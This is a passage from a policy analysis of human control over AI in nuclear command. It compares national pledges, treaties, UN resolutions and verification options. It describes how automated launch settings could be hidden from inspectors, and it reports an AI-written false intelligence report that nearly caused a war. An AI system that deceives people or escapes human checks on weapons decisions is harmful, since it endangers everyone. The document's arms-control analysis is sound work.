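| Pakistan: "meaningful human control" | Barred | Allowed if the crew can judge the situation | Allowed | Unclear | Doubtful if nobody can check it |

All the wordings allow a crew to launch on delegated authority, because they are meant to keep machines from making the decision, not to settle which person makes it. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A commander who followed it would arguably still be under political control, exercised in advance. Delegation fits the American wording slightly awkwardly, because that wording covers decisions "by the President". Blair reported that some American commanders could launch on their own judgement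 during the Cold War. In such a case, the president's earlier grant of authority would have to count as the decision.

Every wording allows a vehicle to be sent to a fixed target, even those that seem to require control throughout. Britain's promise of control "at all times" makes sense only if it means control over whether to use the weapon. If it applied to missiles in flight, Britain would break it within minutes of launching a ballistic missile from a submarine. On the same reading, sending a Poseidon to a particular port would be consistent with Russia's statement, even if nobody could contact it for three days.

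The wordings are least clear about a vehicle that selects its own target. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human in the loop requires an operator to select and authorise "specific targets". If the posture review uses the phrase in that sense, the United States has ruled out a nuclear missile that hunts for ships on its own. But the review applies the phrase to the president's decisions. If a president ordered the destruction of any aircraft carriers in an area of sea, officials could say the missile was only carrying out that order.

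DiNapoli uses cars with adaptive cruise control to show how such disagreements arise. The driver is in the "loop" if it includes steering and switching the system on, but only supervises it if it covers just the car's speed and distance from other traffic. He also cites Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, who considers a person out of the loop if they give only the initial order. By that standard, the president who ordered the carrier attack would be out of the loop when the missile picked a ship.

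The definitions in Gillibrand's bill offer a more practical test. A homing weapon counts as semi-autonomous if its users follow procedures that make it likely to detect only the selected targets when its sensor switches on. A missile fired at a known carrier group a few minutes away could qualify. A torpedo that spent 80 hours crossing an ocean before searching for ships probably could not, because the selected group might have left and other ships might have arrived.

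The Senate draft might also cover such a torpedo, because it refers to the decision to start a "detonation" as well as a launch. A torpedo that picks a ship and explodes beside it arguably makes that decision. But every warhead has a fuze that sets it off automatically, and the senators almost certainly did not mean to ban fuzes. The draft also has no separate ban on AI targeting, so it is less likely to stop a weapon from choosing among ships after a president has ordered the attack.

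The word "informing" matters most for a warning assessment written by AI. The United States, Britain and France have promised that a person will take part in critical steps that inform a decision on nuclear use, such as this one. A promise limited to the decision itself allows software to handle those steps alone. Even the broader promise does not specify how much the person must do. DiNapoli objects that having a human in the loop sets no minimum standard for human involvement, so an officer who forwarded the software's assessment unread might satisfy it.

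American legislators have begun to address this problem for the use of force in general. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a proposal in the House defense bill to make the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports or "materially influence[s]" decisions to use force. The proposal's examples are planning, developing targets and recommending attacks, so it may not cover missile warnings. Gillibrand's bill comes closer because it would let the defense secretary place any AI used in nuclear command, control and communications under its approval process. Officials would then have to test the software in realistic conditions and write down when its users should override it.

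## International agreements, and how compliance could be checked

A government can drop a unilateral promise of human control at any time, and other countries may never find out. A treaty could make the promise binding and give them a way to check it, but no treaty requires a person to decide on a nuclear launch. The main arms control treaties regulate the vehicles that carry nuclear weapons. Their negotiators defined these vehicles by range, location and manner of flight, and seldom by whether anyone was on board.

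### What the treaties on delivery vehicles cover

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty already bans uncrewed nuclear patrols in space. It forbids its parties to put nuclear weapons into orbit, install them on the Moon or station them in space in any other way. It allows ballistic missiles, which only pass through space. According to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 4 in late 2024 to affirm this obligation, and Russia and North Korea were among those that voted against.

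The 1971 Seabed Treaty forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons, or installations for launching them, on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. Within that limit, a state may still place them off its own shores. Russia has reportedly developed a seabed launcher for its Poseidon torpedo, which the treaty would allow only within 12 nautical miles of the Russian coast.

Whether the Seabed Treaty prohibits a Poseidon lying on the seabed without a launcher is harder to determine. When the United States ratified the treaty, its officials explained that a vessel able to move through the water above the seabed counted as a ship even while resting on the bottom. Russia could argue that a waiting Poseidon is a ship in the same sense, but it could hardly do so while also calling Poseidon a weapon to avoid the rules on warships.

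The strategic arms treaties limited the long-range forces of the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. New START, the last of them, took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Poseidon belongs to none of these categories, and neither does Burevestnik, the nuclear-powered cruise missile, because it does not follow a ballistic arc. Either country could raise a "new kind" of strategic weapon in a joint commission, but the other did not have to accept limits on it. Russia maintained that both Poseidon and Burevestnik fell outside the treaty.

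New START defined a heavy bomber as an aeroplane with a range of more than 8,000 kilometres, or one equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. The definition did not mention a crew, so a B-21, with or without pilots, would have counted towards the treaty's limit of 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers.

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It defined a cruise missile as an uncrewed, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned those that deliver weapons. In the 2010s Russia argued that American armed drones such as the MQ-9 fitted this description. The United States replied that a drone takes off from a runway, releases its weapons and returns, while a missile makes a one-way trip. The literal wording favoured Russia, since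 the definition did not require a cruise missile to destroy itself. The American reading fits the treaty's purpose better, because the negotiators in 1987 were trying to eliminate missiles. The two governments never settled the dispute.

| Treaty | Nuclear torpedo (Poseidon) | Nuclear-powered cruise missile (Burevestnik) | Uncrewed nuclear bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
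| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Launcher banned beyond 12 nautical miles; waiting torpedo disputed | Not covered in flight | Not covered |
| INF Treaty, 1988–2019 | Not covered | Not covered, because its claimed range is too long | Disputed if its range was 500 to 5,500 km |
| New START, 2011–2026 | Not covered without a new agreement | Not covered without a new agreement | Counted if it met the definition of a heavy bomber |

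The last two treaties in the table no longer apply. The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Daryl Kimball (2026) warns in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the American and Russian arsenals could now grow for the first time in decades. Kimball heads the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties.

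A new treaty that used the old categories would again fail to cover Poseidon and Burevestnik. Negotiators could instead count any vehicle that carries a nuclear warhead further than a certain distance through air, water or space. That would bring the Poseidon torpedo under a numerical limit, but it would not affect who or what decides to launch it.

### From the Biden–Xi statement to the military AI summits

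On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Kimball, the published accounts of their meeting also include a call for prudent and responsible development of military AI. The two presidents did not define human control or agree on how to check it.

*US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites Lora Saalman of the research institute SIPRI, who called the statement an important point of agreement even though both countries showed signs of building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. Strictly speaking, this does not break the promise, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

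More countries took part in summits on military AI in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in 2026. The Seoul text extended human control to the steps that inform and carry out a decision on nuclear use. Kimball considers the summits useful but says they lack American, Russian and Chinese support. He also thinks they cover too many subjects to make much progress on nuclear weapons.

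The first draft of the US State Department's 2023 declaration on military AI asked governments to keep human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions. The published version, which other countries could endorse, omitted that sentence and had no other nuclear content. Kimball reports that diplomacy on the declaration has stalled under the second Trump administration.

### The UN resolution on nuclear command

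In October 2025 Mexico and five other states, including Austria and Kazakhstan, submitted the UN General Assembly's first draft resolution on AI in nuclear command systems (NC3). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), "demands" that, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons, they maintain human control and oversight over these systems.

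The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to tell other countries voluntarily how they carry them out, as far as national security allows. This request is broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers the whole command system, including warning and communications. The resolution does not define control of a satellite or a radio network, and it would not clearly cover a torpedo that picked its own target after a person had ordered the attack.

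The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted no. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, notes that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China must have abstained. Such resolutions do not bind states.

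Britain and France voted against a text that takes note of their own promise to maintain human control. A vote against it is not evidence that a government wants machines to launch its weapons. The two countries may have objected to the demand covering entire command systems, the pressure to disclose how their policies work, or the link to nuclear disarmament.

The United States opposed a wider resolution on military AI, which the Assembly adopted by 167 to 5, after voting for a similar text in 2024. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation objected to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That objection applies more to a broad programme of talks on military AI than to a narrow rule about nuclear launch.

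Resolution 80/23 put nuclear command back on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026, but no successor text appears to have reached a vote by early December. At the session on 19 October, India's delegate, the MP Manish Tewari, repeated his country's position that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that in December the members of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.

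### The other UN meetings of 2026

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had. According to Kimball, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France made the drafters remove every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, leaving a call for "constructive dialogue". The United States wanted to concentrate on China's growing arsenal. The conference prompted new American and Russian statements on human control, but these were national reports rather than a common commitment.

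In June, UN members and campaign groups met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI. Klare (2026) writes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that it was the first such meeting under UN auspices. Kimball calls the exchanges inconclusive.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members held a review conference in November. Around 100 countries wanted regulation, and many wanted it to be legally binding, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week, and the final session ran past four in the morning, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

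On 21 November the members agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028, without saying whether it would be binding. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat in the chair, called the agreement a concrete result. According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International described it as "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

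Much of the difference between the General Assembly and the conventional weapons talks comes from how they make decisions. The General Assembly can adopt a text over the objections of six nuclear-armed states, but the text does not bind them. In the conventional weapons talks, one state can block a proposal, so anything adopted there is likely to have the support of the major military powers and to require less of them.

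Even a strong agreement in 2028 might not apply to vehicles that carry nuclear weapons, because the convention deals with conventional weapons. A ban on torpedoes that choose which ship to attack could exclude the same torpedo with a nuclear warhead, unless negotiators included it or agreed on a separate rule.

### The American–Chinese dialogue

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold more AI talks when Xi visited the White House in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. War on the Rocks (2026) compares what the governments published afterwards.

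The American account announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with its next exchange due by November. The Chinese account referred more generally to continuing a dialogue on AI and preventing its misuse. It also stated that "AI must be kept under human control". This is broader than the 2024 statement because it is not confined to nuclear weapons, but vaguer because it does not identify any decision that a person must make.

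War on the Rocks points out that the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement and does not restrain either country's AI. It therefore treats the agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals understand each other. The published text does not commit the two governments to discuss nuclear command, although both worry about AI's effect on decisions to use nuclear weapons.

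Shortly before the visit, two scholars in a long-running unofficial dialogue had made more specific proposals. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed that only humans be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai called for a ban on AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. Neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals at the time.

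A ban on autonomous cyberattacks would be hard to apply after an attack. Investigators might find the intrusion and even trace it to another country, but they could not easily tell whether an officer had ordered it or a program had exceeded its instructions.

### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Under New START, inspectors could check compliance by counting weapons. Each missile and bomber had its own identification number, and each side could monitor the other's bases by satellite and carry out up to 18 inspections a year. If 40 of a country's 400 silos broke the rules, inspectors who opened 18 at random would have about an 86 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 40. A country building illegal missiles would also have to hide the factory, transport and storage they required.

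Taking a person out of a launch system might leave inspectors nothing to find. Programmers could change one setting so that the computer could launch the missile without an officer's input, while the silo, missile and cables stayed as they were. They could do this after the inspectors had left and reverse it before the next visit, which New START required the visiting side to announce more than a day ahead. Officers might still sit at their consoles, but their presence would not show that a launch required their input.

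Even if a state let inspectors read its source code, this would help only if they knew that the real system was running the same code. A government would find it as hard to prove that it has no dead hand as to prove that it has one.

Inspectors could use a digital fingerprint to check whether a program had changed without learning how it worked. The fingerprint is a short number that a computer calculates from the entire program, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. Inspectors could record the number one year and compare it the next. But a match would not show that the program required human approval in the first place, or that the government had no second computer elsewhere.

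Kimball suggests that AI that assists with early warning should remain physically disconnected from the equipment that can launch weapons. An inspector could confirm that a cable is absent more easily than that a line of code is absent. However, the inspector would have to see the inside of a launch centre, and somebody could connect the cable later.

Inspectors can also easily misunderstand the equipment they see. An inspector who found a command rocket like Perimeter's would know that the country could relay launch orders after an attack, but not whether a duty officer had to approve them.

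### Shared definitions

Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states broadly agree on keeping people in nuclear decisions but have not specified which actions people must oversee.

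China and the United States define NC3 differently. According to Su and colleagues, the term in China refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions and directing forces. A ban on AI in "NC3" could therefore cover an American warning satellite but not its Chinese equivalent.

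UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is working on a shared dictionary of terms such as autonomy and safety, according to the UN News article *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare*, reposted by kolaking. Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* reports that all five major nuclear powers have funded the institute's new AI centre. The funding suggests that these governments find such work tolerable, perhaps because a dictionary places no obligations on them.

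An agreed definition of human control would give countries common terms to argue over if one accused another of breaking a promise. It would expose few secrets, but it would not reveal how any real system works. To be useful, it would have to list the steps that need a person, such as confirming a warning, ordering an attack, passing on the order and choosing a new target after launch. A country that objected to a step would reveal where it wanted to keep the option of automation. Such objections might be the most informative part of the negotiation, and governments might prefer vague language for the same reason.

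### Hotlines for incidents

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. War on the Rocks recounts that the United States used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two countries agreed to open permanent centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016 Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

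A hotline for AI would let one government tell the other that a program had acted by accident or without permission, or that officials were still investigating. Such messages could matter in a case like the one War on the Rocks reports from spring 2026, in which a false intelligence report written by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China.

China's recent record of answering American calls is discouraging. Chinese officials did not answer calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. According to Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, cited in The Straits Times, nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A torpedo with an 80-hour journey might leave enough time for that, but a ballistic missile would not.

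A hotline message would contain only what the sender chose to disclose. The receiver could not check it quickly, and an attacker could describe a deliberate strike as an accident. An honest sender would also expose a weakness by telling a rival that its software had failed. Governments could limit how much they reveal by agreeing in advance on short standard messages that do not explain the fault. They could also test the line regularly in peacetime to check that someone answers.

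A channel of this kind would have been most useful in cases like the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995, but only if someone in Moscow had passed the message to the radar operators.

### Exchanges on procedures

Governments could also explain to each other how they keep people in control. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of experts on the AI tools in their command systems and how they guard against accidents. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, from the Arms Control Association, suggests adding independent audits and holding technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

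Such talks would reveal more about intentions than about facts. If an American officer explained that two crews must vote to launch a Minuteman, Chinese officials could compare this with what the United States had published and with their own intelligence. They might learn that a practice they had feared did not exist, but they could not confirm that the description was complete, especially if both governments kept the results of their fail-safe reviews secret.

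The main danger is that an enemy could use a description of safeguards to choose targets. If it knew which officers had to approve a launch and how they received their orders, it would know whom to kill and which communication links to cut. A country that already feared a strike on its leaders would therefore have the strongest reason to refuse to disclose its procedures, although they would be among the most important for others to understand. It could still share less sensitive facts, such as the minimum number of people who must act before a launch, without naming their posts or locations.

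Voluntary exchanges are also easy to abandon. Russia announced in 2023 that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency. War on the Rocks argues that a departure from expected behaviour can still serve as an early warning. The warning would be weak, since a government that has automated nothing may stop reporting because relations are bad.

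### Limits on visible hardware

A limit on uncrewed nuclear carriers would be easier to check than a rule about software, but it would need a careful definition. A ban on "uncrewed vehicles carrying nuclear weapons" would cover every nuclear missile. Negotiators would have to limit the ban to vehicles that can return, or that can wait for an order after leaving base. That definition would cover a pilotless bomber on patrol and perhaps a Poseidon on the seabed, but not a Poseidon sent straight to a port.

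Poseidon torpedoes would be fairly easy to count, because they need a specially equipped submarine. Satellites can photograph such boats under construction, and a treaty could assume that each *Khabarovsk* carried its maximum of six torpedoes. This would establish the largest number that Russia could take to sea while exposing little that American satellites do not already see. It would not show how the torpedoes select their targets or whether they can receive a recall signal.

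Compliance would be much harder to check for the B-21. A bomber with a pilotless mode looks the same from outside whether or not pilots are aboard, and finding two pilots during an inspection would not show that later flights will carry them. SALT II, a strategic arms treaty signed in 1979 that never entered into force, tried to address a similar problem by using visible differences related to an aircraft's function to distinguish bombers that could carry cruise missiles from those that could not. Pilotless flight depends largely on software and communications equipment, so there may be no equally obvious external sign that a bomber is capable of it.

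Countries could instead forbid nuclear weapons on any aircraft or vessel that can operate without a crew. The United States would then have to remove either the nuclear role or the uncrewed option from the B-21, and it has shown no sign of wanting to do either. A narrower promise never to fly nuclear weapons without a crew would require almost no change to US plans, because the Air Force plans to fly the B-21 with two pilots. But other countries could not verify that promise without knowing which flights carried nuclear weapons.

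Inspectors could check small drones and uncrewed boats for nuclear warheads. New START let inspectors use radiation detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact non-nuclear. The same method could show that a vehicle carries no warhead without exposing its design. It would work less well on a vehicle with its own reactor, and inspectors would need to get near the right vehicles to use it.

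Kimball wants the five major nuclear powers to start with a freeze on their strategic launchers. He puts the totals at fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China, including unfilled silos, and 96 for Britain and France together. Countries could check much of this with satellites and other remote means, without inspectors on the ground. A freeze would make some forces more predictable but would not keep people in control of them. Russia could also go on building Poseidons unless the freeze defined launchers more widely than New START did.

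### Crawford's code of conduct

In *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct*, Emily Crawford (2026), a law professor at the University of Sydney, proposes 15 rules for nuclear command systems. She expects states to reject a treaty because they keep these systems secret and have grown reluctant to negotiate binding agreements on security, so she suggests a voluntary code. Rules 1 to 6 restate existing legal duties, drawing heavily on Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, and the other nine recommend good practice.

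| Rules | What they ask of states | What outsiders could observe | What compliance could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3, 6 | Obey the law on the use of force, attacks and neutrality, and set out how | Published doctrine and conduct in war | When a state would strike, and whether it can cancel an attack |
| 4–5 | Train personnel in the law, including the duty to refuse clearly illegal orders | Training material, if published | Little |
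| 7, 14 | Require two people for launch decisions and keep humans in the decision chain | Very little | Who must approve a launch |
| 8 | Keep weapons away from command posts and warning sites | Some of it, by satellite | The location of command posts |
| 9, 13 | Use separate communications and do not share essential technology | Very little | The layout of the network |
| 10 | Join a secure hotline | Whether other states answer | Little |
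| 11–12 | Do not attack nuclear command or take reprisals against it | Attacks, though not always who ordered them | Which systems a state most wants to protect |
| 15 | Set up a body to monitor compliance | Its reports | Depends on its powers |

Rules 7 and 14 come closest to a ban on autonomy in launch. Crawford wants at least two authorised people to agree to any launch and does not want AI to replace either of them. Taken literally, this would change American practice at the top, where the president alone decides. Under Rule 14, humans should be "on the decision chain" and AI should not make the launch decision, but the rule does not specify how much of the warning a person must check.

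The code would also conflict with current military plans. Rule 9 calls for communications that conventional forces do not share, but the Pentagon plans to connect nuclear command to a joint network. Rules 11 and 12 would protect an enemy's command system even in wartime, when attacking it might look like the best way to prevent a launch. Crawford would protect it because a leader who loses contact and reliable intelligence may escalate by mistake. If the enemy has a system like Perimeter, an attack on its communications could also help to satisfy one of the conditions for launch.

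The code deals less with delivery. Under rule 3, a state would have to explain what provisions it has for cancelling or suspending a nuclear attack. An honest answer would publicly reveal whether its missiles had a recall link, which would help people trying to prevent a mistake but also anyone trying to steal the recall code. The rules cover a torpedo that selects its own target only through the general law on attacks.

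Crawford's model is the Hague Code of Conduct against ballistic missile proliferation, adopted in 2002. Its 144 subscribers include the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India. They promise to announce missile and space launches in advance and to submit a yearly declaration of their policies and launches.

The Hague Code shows that nuclear-armed states will accept voluntary rules about sensitive weapons, but its success may not carry over to command systems. Other countries can see a rocket launch and compare it with the announcement, but they have no comparable way to check a declaration that two people must approve every nuclear strike. The monitoring body in rule 15 could collect such declarations and ask about contradictions, but it could not confirm the declarations without access to the systems.

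### The case against a new rule

The United States and China both fear that restraint would help the other. Trump has warned that broad limits could give China an advantage, according to The Straits Times. China suspects that many American technology controls are meant to preserve American dominance, and argues that AI safety should not become an excuse for technological barriers. War on the Rocks notes that AI changes quickly and has many civilian uses, so governments hesitate to limit a technology whose military value they cannot yet judge.

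These objections are serious for a general treaty on military AI but weaker against a ban on automatic nuclear launch, because such a ban would not stop anyone from developing better models, using AI in logistics or even improving warning software. The United States, Britain and France have already promised more than the ban would require. A government could still refuse to join by arguing that a national promise is enough. Russia's objection to undefined terms like "meaningful human control" is a reason to list the forbidden acts instead.

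The hardest objection to answer is that compliance would be difficult to verify. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while secretly running a huge weapons programme. A government that gave up automated launch might likewise fear that its rival had only pretended to.

However, cheating would bring less advantage here than it did with biological weapons. A dead hand has no deterrent value while it is secret, and a country whose missile submarines can survive an attack does not need to match one. The secret system would still endanger everybody through false alarms, but the honest country would face that danger with or without an agreement. That country would lose little by signing, unless it feared for its own ability to retaliate or came to rely on the other side's promise and stopped looking for evidence of cheating.
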